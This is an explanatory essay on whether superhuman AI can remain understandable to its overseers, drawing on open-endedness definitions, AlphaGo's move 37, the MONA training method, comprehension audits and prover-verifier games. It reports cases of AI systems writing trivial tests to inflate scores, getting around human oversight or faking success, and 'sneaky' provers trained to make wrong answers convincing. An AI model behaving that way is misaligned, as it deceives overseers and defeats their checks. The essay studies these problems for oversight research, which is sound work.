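# Can a superhuman AI stay understandable to its human overseers and still make discoveries beyond them?

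## What do "novel" and "learnable" mean, and who judges?

Google DeepMind built AlphaGo, a computer program that plays the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. It had trained first on thousands of games by human experts and then by playing against versions of itself, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move looked so odd that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, recalled in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo five months before the match, said on Google Arts & Culture that move 37 went against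 all conventional teaching and that no experienced player would ever have made it.

A superhuman AI is a system that does something better than any person can. AlphaGo was superhuman at one game, Go. Researchers now also use the word for real or imagined systems that outdo people across a wide range of tasks, including science and engineering.

Interpretability research tries to explain why a model behaves as it does, chiefly from its internal workings. It exists because modern AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. No engineer can tell why a system made a move by reading those numbers.

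Oversight means reviewing what a system produces, correcting it, and stopping it if necessary. Informed oversight also requires the supervisor to understand what the system did, and why, well enough to judge it. This is hard when the system is better at the task than the supervisor. For example, someone who could veto any AlphaGo move that looked like a mistake might well have vetoed move 37.

People want discoveries that surprise them, and they also want to understand the system that makes them. To ask whether they can have both, it helps to define "surprise" and "understand". The most widely used attempt is in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

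### The definition

A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which can be moves, proofs, programs, designs, or anything else that someone can examine. An observer sees the first t artifacts and then predicts a later one, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how bad that prediction is. One common measure is the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to the artifact that actually appeared. The loss is then 1 bit for a coin toss and about 13.3 bits for a move that the observer gave a probability of 1 in 10,000. Because the system's output may be partly random, the definition uses the expected loss, E ℓ(t, T), which is roughly the average loss over many identical copies of the system.

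The system shows novelty if:

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E ℓ(t, T′) > E ℓ(t, T)

A system counts as novel if, whenever the observer stops learning, every artifact still to come is eventually followed by another that the observer would predict even less well. Each artifact need not be more surprising than the one before, so a system can produce a long run of routine work and still count as novel, as long as something harder to predict eventually follows.

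The system is learnable if:

for every T and all t < t′ < T, E ℓ(t′, T) < E ℓ(t, T)

Here the artifact stays the same, and seeing more of the earlier artifacts must always make it easier for the observer to predict. Hughes and colleagues admit that this is strict, since a single unhelpful artifact breaks it. They suggest a looser version in which extra experience only has to be unlikely to make the prediction worse.

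A system is open-ended for an observer if and only if what it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer. The idea comes from a remark by the researcher Lisa Soros that people watching such a system will be surprised, but "in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

Television noise shows why the definition needs both novelty and learnability. Suppose a television displays random static. An observer can learn the statistics of the static. The individual dots remain unpredictable after that, but they are no more unpredictable tomorrow than today, so the static isn't novel. Now suppose a remote control keeps switching the television to some arbitrary new kind of noise. Each switch may surprise her, but earlier channels carry no information about the next one, so the noise is novel without being learnable.

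In the paper's other illustration, the system stays the same and the observer changes. A system that designs aircraft is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, who finds the designs new and can learn from them. It is not open-ended for a mouse, which might find the designs novel but could never grasp the principles behind them. Nor is it open-ended for a superintelligent alien who already knows everything about flight and can analyse each design with ease but finds nothing new.

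### An illustration with numbers

The following figures are invented, and serve only to show how the two conditions behave. Suppose the expected loss is simply the distance between the artifact and the last one the observer has seen:

ℓ(t, T) = T − t

Novelty holds because, for a fixed t, the loss on artifact T + 1 is always one higher than on artifact T. Learnability holds too, because each additional artifact seen lowers the loss by one.

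Now suppose that the observer can retain only m artifacts, and that any m artifacts are equally useful to her. Her loss becomes:

ℓ(t, T) = T − min(t, m)

With m = 3, her predictions of the tenth artifact go like this:

| Artifacts seen (t) | Loss on artifact 10, unlimited memory | Loss on artifact 10, memory of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | 4 | 7 |
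| 9 | 1 | 7 |

Her loss falls from 8 to 7 when she sees the third artifact and then stays at 7 however long she watches. From that point on, the system is no longer learnable for her, but it is still novel, because her loss would still be higher on artifact 11 than on artifact 10. The system itself has not changed, but for her it has become something like the television with the remote control.

It gets worse if she reviews each artifact as it arrives, as a supervisor normally would. With unlimited memory, the loss on the next artifact is always 1, but with a memory of three it is 1 for the fourth artifact, 7 for the tenth and 97 for the hundredth.

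However, the definition doesn't specify how much the loss must rise or fall. If the loss were 1 − 1/(T − t + 1), it would rise from one half to two thirds to three quarters as the artifacts got further away, but it would never reach 1. Both conditions would hold, yet the observer would never be more than mildly surprised. With the original formula, an observer who has seen ten artifacts instead of one lowers her loss on the thousandth only from 999 to 990. The system counts as learnable for her, even though she has learned very little about where it is going.

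### Time horizons and human memory

Because no real observer can watch forever, Hughes and colleagues give each observer a time horizon, τ, and ask whether the conditions hold for t and T below it. If they do, the system is finitely open-ended with that horizon. If they hold however large τ is, the system is infinitely open-ended.

Their example of a finite case is AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion task variants. A person watching AdA train keeps seeing it acquire abilities she would not have predicted. After about a month of training, the novelty levels off because the range of tasks and the size of the agent's neural network limit what it can learn.

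AdA runs out of novelty, but with a human observer, learnability can fail first. The paper's example is a reader working through Wikipedia in order of increasing difficulty. For a long time the articles keep surprising her, and what she has read helps her with the next ones, because human knowledge is connected. Then her memory fills up. She forgets what a derivative is, and the article on the chain rule, which she could once have followed, becomes hard again. A longer history stops helping her, as in the table above. In a narrow field such as elliptic curve cryptography, novelty would run out first, because she would finish the articles with memory to spare.

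According to Hughes and colleagues, human technology has kept advancing past this limit because people compress what they learn, turning many particular findings into a few general ones that a society can hold in its collective memory. In the illustration, a good theory lets the observer fit far more than three artifacts into three places. An AI system may have a much larger memory to begin with, so its output may remain learnable to itself long after it has stopped being learnable to human observers. This is one reason the paper gives human observers priority on safety.

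In 2024 Hughes and colleagues used the same reasoning to judge that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, were not open-ended. Developers typically trained them on a fixed body of data, so an observer able to model that data would eventually stop being surprised, as with the static. The models might look open-ended to people, but only because the data covered so much that people forgot it faster than they could exhaust it. The paper also described ways out, including search, new data and an external test of whether an idea works. Systems built along those lines now exist. Hassabis describes AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that searches through possible programs for more efficient algorithms, and says it had "its own Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply matrices. The 2024 argument still applies to a model that someone trains once on fixed data and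 then only samples from, but people no longer use AI for discovery that way.

### Who judges

The same system can be novel and learnable to one observer but not to another. In Go, for example, Hughes and colleagues imagine an oracle who already knows perfect play and tries to predict how well AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, will do against it. No version of AlphaZero is novel to the oracle. To an average club player, AlphaZero becomes novel early in its training but at some point stops being learnable, because the player cannot work out how to use such strange moves to improve. An expert can keep learning from it for longer.

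Move 37 is less surprising when judged by a later program. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have inserted one other exchange and then played the same move. A low probability also doesn't make a move superhuman. Google gave the same figure, 1 in 10,000, for Lee Sedol's move 78 in the fourth game, which helped him win.

The observer also has to choose what to predict. The loss encodes this choice, which is how the definition accounts for what is interesting. A research student following another laboratory's papers, for example, will try to predict the methods and ignore the fonts. A spectator who tries to predict only the winner of AlphaGo's games will soon say "AlphaGo" every time and find nothing novel, while one who tries to predict the moves will be surprised for years. The paper requires the observer to fix the loss in advance, without knowing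 the system. Otherwise, she could discard the system's artifacts, invent her own and declare those novel and learnable.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, adopt the definition and note that it introduces subjectivity. Hughes and colleagues have two replies. First, once the observer is fixed, researchers can test the claim by measuring how well people predict the system. Second, all sufficiently rational observers might eventually agree, if their predictions came to approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable explanation of the data. The first reply seems more useful for oversight, because the people who supervise an AI system are not ideal reasoners with endless time, and they differ considerably. A system could be open-ended for a few specialists but look like noise to the official who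 has to approve its use.

A more basic objection is that the definition leaves out whether the system improves at anything. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, point out that an agent could keep producing novel and learnable strategies without acquiring information that improves its performance. They replace the observer with a reward. They study the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives an uncertain payoff. The bit-equivalent of a given expected reward is the minimum information about the environment that an agent needs to choose an action that achieves it. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward enough that the average bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time.

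This separates useful information from the rest. For example, ten slot machines might each always pay the same unknown amount between 0 and 1. One pull reveals a machine's amount to infinitely many decimal places, which is mathematically an infinite amount of information. But naming the best machine takes at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits, so the bit-equivalent can't exceed that and the environment is not open-ended. Zhu and Van Roy show that most standard bandit problems fail their test, and they construct one that passes, with infinitely many features whose value the agent can keep discovering.

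This definition describes progress better, but it doesn't help a supervisor because it leaves out the human observer. An agent could fully meet the condition while nobody had any idea what it was doing. A definition used to judge whether people can follow a superhuman system has to keep the human observer.

### Predicting and understanding

"Learnable" means that the observer gets better at predicting, which is a weaker requirement than understanding. The standard example is Johannes Kepler, who found the geometric patterns of the planets' orbits. He could predict with great accuracy where a planet would be, but could not explain why the orbits had those shapes. Isaac Newton's laws of motion and gravitation explained them, and also applied to much else.

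Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, repeated this history with a neural network in place of the astronomer. They simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions were accurate even for solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the gravitational force on a planet. If the network had learned anything like Newton's mechanics from the orbits, a few examples should have been enough. Instead, its force predictions were poor, and they implied a nonsensical law of gravitation that changed depending on which portion of the data the researchers used. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks. A follow-up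 paper, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), investigates what caused this failure.

By the definition's standard, that transformer is an excellent observer because its loss is low on every orbit. Similarly, a human overseer who has watched thousands of a system's outputs might predict the next one rather well but still be unable to say what the system would do if the task changed. In Go, for example, researchers searching for weaknesses found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, and Hughes and colleagues note that these strategies are simple enough for amateurs to learn. Studying a system's ordinary play, however closely, may not reveal such weaknesses.

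People can also understand things they could not have predicted. A mathematician may follow every line of a proof she would never have guessed, and a Go professional can see the point of move 37 once the game is over. The formal condition counts this understanding only indirectly, if what someone learned from one artifact helps them predict another.

### What there is to understand

An overseer who wants to "understand" a superhuman system may want to understand what it produced, the reasoning that led to it, or the system itself and its aims. Move 37 shows that someone can have one of these kinds of understanding and largely lack another.

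The move itself is no longer very mysterious. Players of all levels have studied it since 2016, and anyone can look at the board and see how the stone affected the rest of the game.

The reasoning behind the move is less clear. The day after the game, Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who was commentating on the match, relayed the programmers' explanation to the American Go E-Journal. AlphaGo's pattern-matching had given the move a probability of about one in ten thousand. The move was at the edge of the search, but it became the first choice when the program worked through the variations that followed. Redmond added, "I still don't really understand the mechanics of it." His account of the procedure is correct as far as it goes, but it includes none of the reasons a Go teacher would give, such as what the stone threatens or protects.

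AlphaGo's aim, by contrast, was clear. Its designers trained it to win at Go, and it could only place stones. With a system that writes software or runs experiments, the aim is often what the overseer most needs to know and has the least direct evidence about. If she checks a program line by line and finds it sound, she can use it, but she still won't know why the system chose that design over another, or whether it would work as honestly on a task that nobody was going to check.

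Hughes and colleagues' definition can apply to any of these, depending on what the observer treats as the artifact. For AlphaGo, they chose the whole policy (the rule by which the program picks its moves) at successive stages of training, rather than single moves. They judged AlphaGo open-ended because each new policy could beat even people who had learned from the earlier ones. An observer who learned to predict those policies would know a great deal about how AlphaGo behaves. There is little else to know about a Go program, since the rules of the game state its aim.

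## Why might oversight limit what a system discovers?

AlphaGo could only place stones on a board, so its supervisors lost little by not following its reasoning. They would lose much more with a system that designs drugs or writes its own successor's software. Hughes and colleagues argue that people have to keep understanding such a system, both to keep it safe and to get any use out of it. If they are right, oversight and useful discovery both depend on human understanding, so requiring it would limit discovery little. But people can often use a result they don't understand, and a rule that demands understanding would deprive them of such results.

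### The argument that safety and usefulness go together

The core of the argument takes up one paragraph of the paper. Its steps are roughly these:

1. To oversee and direct an open-ended system in an informed way, people need to understand at least part of the significance of what it produces.
2. This becomes harder as the artifacts grow more complex.
3. Past some point, people can no longer give informed oversight or guidance, so the system may be unsafe.
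4. By then people can no longer learn from the artifacts either, so the system has also stopped being open-ended for them.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that any open-ended system people want to build should be able to "bring human observers along with it". On this view, making the system understandable is a core problem for usefulness as well as safety.

Step 1 requires only that people partly understand an artifact's significance. A hospital can supervise the use of a drug if its doctors know what the drug treats, at what dose and with what side effects, even if nobody knows how it works in the body. People also need to understand significance to steer the system towards results worth pursuing. Hughes and colleagues warn that in a field as broad as mathematics or protein design, a system could keep producing obscure theorems or useless proteins. They suggest that the system should actively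 bring unexpected and possibly important results to people's attention.

Step 2 doesn't follow from the definition of open-endedness. Novelty requires artifacts that are harder to predict, but a surprising artifact can be very simple. Move 37, for example, was a single stone. A new theory can even make many earlier results easier to understand. It is reasonable, though, to expect software and engineering designs to grow more complex.

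The argument is weakest between steps 3 and 4, because "learnable" refers to prediction, while informed oversight requires understanding. People can have either without the other, so a system can become unsafe well before or well after it stops being open-ended for them. Better explanations would help with both problems, but it doesn't follow that safety and usefulness require the same thing.

The paper suggests two remedies. Researchers could automate interpretability, although the explanations would have to keep up with whatever the system invents, or they could build systems whose goal includes teaching people.

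### Results that are useful before anyone understands them

If people were allowed to use only what they understood, they would have to go without some useful discoveries, at least for a time. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain. A faster algorithm saves computing time even for people who can't see why it is correct. If AlphaGo had been advising a human team that only wanted to win, the team would have benefited from move 37 immediately, even if the explanation came after the game.

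A brilliant strategy and a disastrous one can look equally strange. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, point out that move 37 was good because Go has a perfectly specified reward, since a player either wins or doesn't. Where the reward only approximates what people want, an incomprehensible strategy may be a good one that humans never discovered, or a bad one that scores well because the approximation fails in unfamiliar situations. They doubt that people can always tell which it is, or even notice that they need to check.

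*AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases in which AI systems surprised their own developers. Some algorithms devised quantum optics experiments that had seemed impossible. Others got around human oversight in physical manipulation tasks, or sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to fake success. The collection presents these as a single problem of aligning models with human values without making them less creative.

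Understanding a surprising result is one way to tell whether it is good or bad, but understanding takes time, and for some results a test is faster.

### Where oversight restricts discovery

Oversight can restrict a system during training, through its design, or after it has produced a result. These restrictions have different drawbacks and would leave different evidence.

**Training.** In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. Normally, a reward at the end also strengthens the steps that came before it. The system can therefore learn an early move that nobody understands, simply because it tends to lead to a win. Farquhar and colleagues propose a training method, MONA, that removes this link. In simplified form, for a situation s and an action a:

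ordinary training: choose a to maximise r(s, a) + expected later rewards

MONA: choose a to maximise r(s, a) + A(s, a)

Here r is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. She must make it without seeing the outcome. The system can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look promising to her.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that such a system would miss some excellent strategies, and say that move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to reach. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, make the general objection in a passage quoted in reading notes on *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They write that having an expert judge actions in advance usually puts "an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance". That ceiling may still be well above the expert's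 own performance, because recognising a good step is often easier than thinking of one. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues expect that MONA could produce superhuman systems.

The main MONA experiment shows that the restriction can also help. A language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model graded the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor programs could pass, so its measured score rose while its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Under MONA, the measured score was lower and the programs were better, even though the researchers scored both versions by the same rules. The experiment was small, with only two steps, and the researchers had prompted the model to start out as a bad programmer.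 They don't recommend MONA for current systems.

If restricted training is what limits discovery, the loss should be largest where people can score outcomes exactly, as in Go, and should shrink or become a gain where the score is flawed. Later review could not recover the missing discoveries, because the system never produces them. Researchers could detect the loss only by training a second system without the restriction.

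Developers can also design a system to rule out opaque methods, for instance by requiring it to reason in readable language. In *Position*, a revised version of their 2025 paper on open-ended systems, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) suggest a budget for complexity or novelty that limits how far each artifact may depart from the last.

Requiring a system to use readable methods should lower its performance wherever the best method has no readable form, including on routine tasks that nobody was going to check. Hiring more reviewers would not reduce that loss, but inventing better readable methods would. How much performance developers give up in practice has to be measured. A readable method also doesn't guarantee a readable result. A short program that works through millions of cases may be easy to understand even though no person could take in its output.

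**Review.** A system can make discoveries at full speed while people hold back each result until they have reviewed it. This should produce a growing backlog, which extra reviewers can shorten. Nothing is permanently lost unless a result loses value while it waits.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a rule of this kind for companies that use AI to build AI. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain it without AI help. If they failed, they would have to stop developing it, and the company would have to pause any release that depended on it, until they had filled the gaps in their understanding.

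The proposal requires less understanding than its name suggests. Contributors have to know how they designed a system and what their experiments found, but they don't have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, which nobody in the industry can yet do. Auditors would also check only a sample of the work. If people fail to understand a quarter of it, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one case. If they fail to understand only 5%, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

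Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't keep up. Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes at 224 organisations with open-source AI projects and found that accounts that submit changes in bulk received far less human review than the rest. Review of the other accounts' changes declined too. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with visible signs of AI use, and to 46% for changes without them.

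The comment rate is only a rough measure of attention, and it fell for both kinds of change, so AI use may not fully explain the drop. Still, people continued to formally review about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI. Reviews seem to have become less thorough, rather than changes waiting longer for review. Under pressure, an organisation that is supposed to wait until it understands a change may settle for understanding it less well.

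Delay can also cause discoveries to be lost. When a system builds on its own earlier results, people who hold back one result also hold back whatever would have followed from it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, notes that overseeing software agents that people use to get things done quickly can undermine the agents' main selling point, which is that they work on their own.

### An illustration with a review budget

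The following numbers are invented. A system produces three results, and reviewers have 10 hours a week to understand them.

| Result | Value | Hours to explain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 10 |
| C | 20 | 1,000 |

Suppose the organisation uses only what its reviewers understand by the end of the first week, and drops the rest. Covering both A and B would give a value of 13, but it takes 11 hours, one more than the reviewers have. Their best option is B alone, for a value of 8 out of a possible 33. If they start with A because it offers the most value per hour, they get only 5.

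If the organisation uses whatever passes a test, and all three results pass, it has the full 33 at once. It also has a risk that the test missed something. Suppose C is worth 20 if it is sound but does 100 worth of damage if it has a hidden flaw. With a probability p of such a flaw, the expected value of using C is:

20(1 − p) − 100p = 20 − 120p

Using C is worthwhile on average if p is below one in six. If the damage would be 1,000, p has to be below about one in 50. So a test that is good enough for a scheduling program may be far from good enough for a pathogen-related experiment, even if it is equally accurate in both cases.

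The organisation could also keep every result and use each one once its reviewers understand it. They finish B in the first week, A in the second, and C after a little over 101 weeks. If C loses 1% of its remaining value each week, it is worth about 7 by then.

| Rule | Value in use after one week | Value in use eventually | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only what is understood | 8 | 8 | Losing A and C; believing a wrong explanation |
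| Use what passes a test | 33 | 33, if all are sound | Flaws that the test doesn't cover |
| Use later, once understood | 8 | Up to 33 | Lost value, a growing backlog and pressure to cut review short |

The third rule looks better than it is because the example assumes that the system stops after three results. If it produced three similar results every week, the two easier ones alone would take 11 hours to review, and only 10 are available. Reviewers who always began with the quickest would never get to C.

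The table covers only restrictions on review. With restricted training, C might not exist, and the organisation would think it was choosing between A and B. With a restricted design, the system might find a plainer version of C that takes 9 hours to explain and is worth 12 instead of 20, a 40% loss. But reviewers could understand both this version and A within the first week, for a total of 17, more than twice the 8 they managed before. When review time is scarce, a less capable system can produce more that people can use.

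The second rule depends on having a test. Cao and Yang observe in *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) that AI has made its fastest discoveries where checking is easy, formal and automatic, as in code and mathematics. A drug candidate may need years of trials, but researchers at least know what would count as success. A new concept can be harder still to judge. No existing measure could have shown the full value of "entropy" or "gene" when scientists introduced them, because much of it came from theories and experiments that the concepts later made possible. Cao and Yang call this the verifier gap. An organisation that used only what passed a test would therefore also restrict discovery, by favouring questions whose answers can already be checked. The test also has to be out of the system's reach, as the programming experiment showed.

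### Is the conflict unavoidable?

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) describe the conflict as a tension between creativity and control. They imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, including discoveries that make better weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell each other, and progress suffers badly.

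Ecoffet and colleagues cite evidence from biology on both sides. Breeders turned wolves into dogs and produced tame foxes within 30 generations, so people can sometimes steer a process as open-ended as evolution. But when people released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, the toads caused ecological havoc and failed to control it. The researchers leave open whether anyone can resolve the tension.

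Sheth and colleagues built on this in 2025 and gave two reasons why control is difficult. A system without fixed objectives can reach solutions that nobody could have specified, but the same freedom makes it hard to steer towards valuable and safe ones. And because the system and its environment keep changing, earlier guidance may go out of date. They also describe a trade-off between safety, speed and novelty, which they call the "Impossible Triangle". A safe and novel system has to be slow, a fast and novel one is high-risk, and a fast and safe one is predictable. They argue that drug discovery should put safety first and accept slower exploration, while games and art can take more risks for novelty.

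The 2025 text says that optimising two of the three "often compromises the third". The 2026 version makes the stronger claim that improving any two "necessarily degrades the third".

That can only be true of a system that is already as good as it could be on all three, and most systems aren't. Fixing a careless security hole, for example, makes a system safer without making it slower or less inventive. In the programming experiment, the more restricted training method also produced the better programs. Farquhar and colleagues describe the trade-off more carefully, as a frontier between a system's capacity for "novel excellence" and the strength of people's evidence that its actions are beneficial. Developers can improve both until they reach the frontier, where they have to give up some of one to get more of the other. New methods may also move the frontier.

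Sheth and colleagues' formal argument doesn't establish the stronger claim either. They derive unpredictability from the novelty condition, which holds the observer's knowledge fixed while comparing artifacts produced later and later, but real overseers keep learning. In the earlier illustration with unlimited memory, artifacts became ever harder to predict from a fixed starting point, yet for an observer who kept learning, the next artifact was never harder to predict than the last. Novelty therefore threatens oversight only if people also stop keeping up with what the system produces.

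Unpredictable artifacts aren't necessarily dangerous. AlphaGo's moves astonished professional Go players but could not hurt anyone. The 2026 paper includes a version of this point: alignment failures don't follow from novelty and learnability alone, and require a separate account of human values.

Sheth and colleagues give OpenClaw as a real example. This software agent reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch. Its public registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. This is good evidence that safety work fell behind growth, but not that better checks would have slowed growth much.

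Sheth and colleagues' recommendations would still make sense if safety, speed and novelty didn't necessarily conflict. They want oversight that adapts as systems change, limits on exploration where failures would be severe, continuous safety testing and mandatory audits of the most capable systems. All of these are reasonable if developers in a hurry often sacrifice safety and nobody requires them to disclose it. In reply to critics, Sheth and colleagues say they don't want to constrain open-ended AI development broadly, and they ask developers to be explicit about how they balance these goals. Some of their proposals fit better with the view that the trade-off is common but not inevitable. Overseers that improve alongside the system they watch would be most valuable if they allowed more safety and more novelty at the same speed, which would be impossible if the trade-off were inevitable.

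## How much performance is lost when a system is made easier to follow?

If safety and inventiveness sometimes conflict, it matters how much of one people must give up to get the other. Researchers have measured this trade-off in small systems. The performance lost when a system is trained or built to be easier to follow is often called the legibility tax, where legibility means how easily a given reader can follow and check an output. Researchers can measure the tax by giving the more legible system and an unrestricted one the same budget and comparing their results, or by requiring the same results and comparing the resources each uses.

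### Solutions that a weaker model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured this loss in performance on grade-school mathematics, using language models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. They trained a baseline model by rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and began to work through each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

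*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that contractors given 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking is most useful.

A similar pattern appears among models that reason at length. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University collected 84,000 pieces of written reasoning from 12 models and gave weaker models incomplete versions to finish. The reasoning of the highest-performing and most efficient models helped the weaker ones least. But the models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much performance any one of them would lose if it were made more legible.

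To get that figure, Kirchner and colleagues trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. The smaller model stood in for a human reader. In their main experiment, it had used about a thousandth as much computation in its initial training. Each round of the game went like this:

1. The researchers collected solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct and half incorrect. They trained the verifier to tell the two apart.
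2. They then trained the prover, telling it on each problem to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing. A sneaky prover earned reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier found convincing.
3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data, so that a trick which had fooled one verifier was less likely to fool the next.

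Ideally, the helpful prover always writes a correct solution that the verifier accepts, and no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept an incorrect one. Real models only approximate this, but the sneaky prover's mistakes did become harder to spot. In one late example, it had to work out how many gallons of paint would cover 1,150 square feet, at 400 square feet a gallon. It wrote 3.25 instead of 2.875, rounded up to four gallons instead of three, and reasoned correctly from there.

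The helpful prover became more accurate and easier to check over the rounds of training. By the end, the contractors could judge its solutions as well as they had judged those of the original model, which imitated human derivations. But it was less accurate than a model trained for correctness alone, and OpenAI reports that its accuracy improved half as much.

The evidence on human checking is fairly good, with 15,983 judgements from 75 contractors, four of whom the researchers excluded because they did no better than chance. But it covers only quick checks, and someone with ten minutes might do much better on a hard-to-follow solution. The evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch is weaker because it comes from a pilot with 10 contractors. They saw the rounds in order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

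The method also depended on how much weaker the verifier was than the prover. When the two were the same size, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the work. If so, people could also be unable to check the work of a system that is far enough ahead of them.

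### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues thought they had probably overestimated the performance loss, because their prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to justify it. Mathematicians, by contrast, fill pages with false starts before writing up a proof.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy gap in the earlier experiment at 20 percentage points, with 60% for the legible model and 80% for the one trained only for correctness. To close it, they used separate models for solving problems and explaining the solutions. They first trained a solver for correctness and then left it unchanged. They trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier could check it, while keeping the same answer. A sneaky translator received the correct answer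 and had to argue convincingly for a different one.

| System | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained much as in the earlier game | 22.3% |

Training for correctness gained 47.4 percentage points. The single prover kept only 12.7 of those points, a little over a quarter, while the translator kept almost all of them.

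This result is encouraging. Kim and Lee showed that translation preserved accuracy, and they noticed that the translations became shorter and better structured, but they didn't test whether people could check them more easily. They also used small models that were already old. Their single prover couldn't reason before writing its proof, which they acknowledge may have been another main cause of its poor score. Even then, the remedy would be much the same, since the model would need room to work on the problem before explaining its answer.

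A more important limit is that a translation may not show an overseer how the solver reached its answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, which it did 99.8% of the time. Interpretability researchers usually use the word more strictly, to mean how accurately an explanation reports what produced the behaviour. Kim and Lee's translator could replace the solver's method with a completely different argument and still count as faithful. Someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right can still use such a translation, but it won't explain why the solver chose that answer.

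The translator also has to keep the solver's answer when it is wrong, and in the mathematical version of the game, it then gets a higher reward for making that answer convincing. For training, the researchers changed the reward to penalize highly convincing versions of wrong answers, which they could do only because they knew the right answers.

### Networks with most of their connections removed

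People can understand a clear solution without understanding the network that wrote it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to build language models whose internal workings people could follow.

A network's weights are the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another. In an ordinary, or dense, network, almost none of the weights are zero, so each neuron is connected to many others. A concept may be spread over many neurons, each of which may also help represent many unrelated concepts. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks in which most weights had to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

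When each neuron has only a few connections, spreading a concept over many neurons uses up connections the network needs for other things. Training therefore tends to put a concept in one place and link it directly to whatever uses it. The part of the network that carries out a given task, called a circuit, becomes smaller, and fewer unrelated tasks run through it.

To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in the programming language Python. In one, the model has to close quoted text with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they switched off as many parts of the network as they could, by freezing them at their average activity, while keeping the network's error below a fixed limit. They then counted the connections in the remaining circuit. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code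 equally well. When the researchers switched off only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. A later part of the network uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

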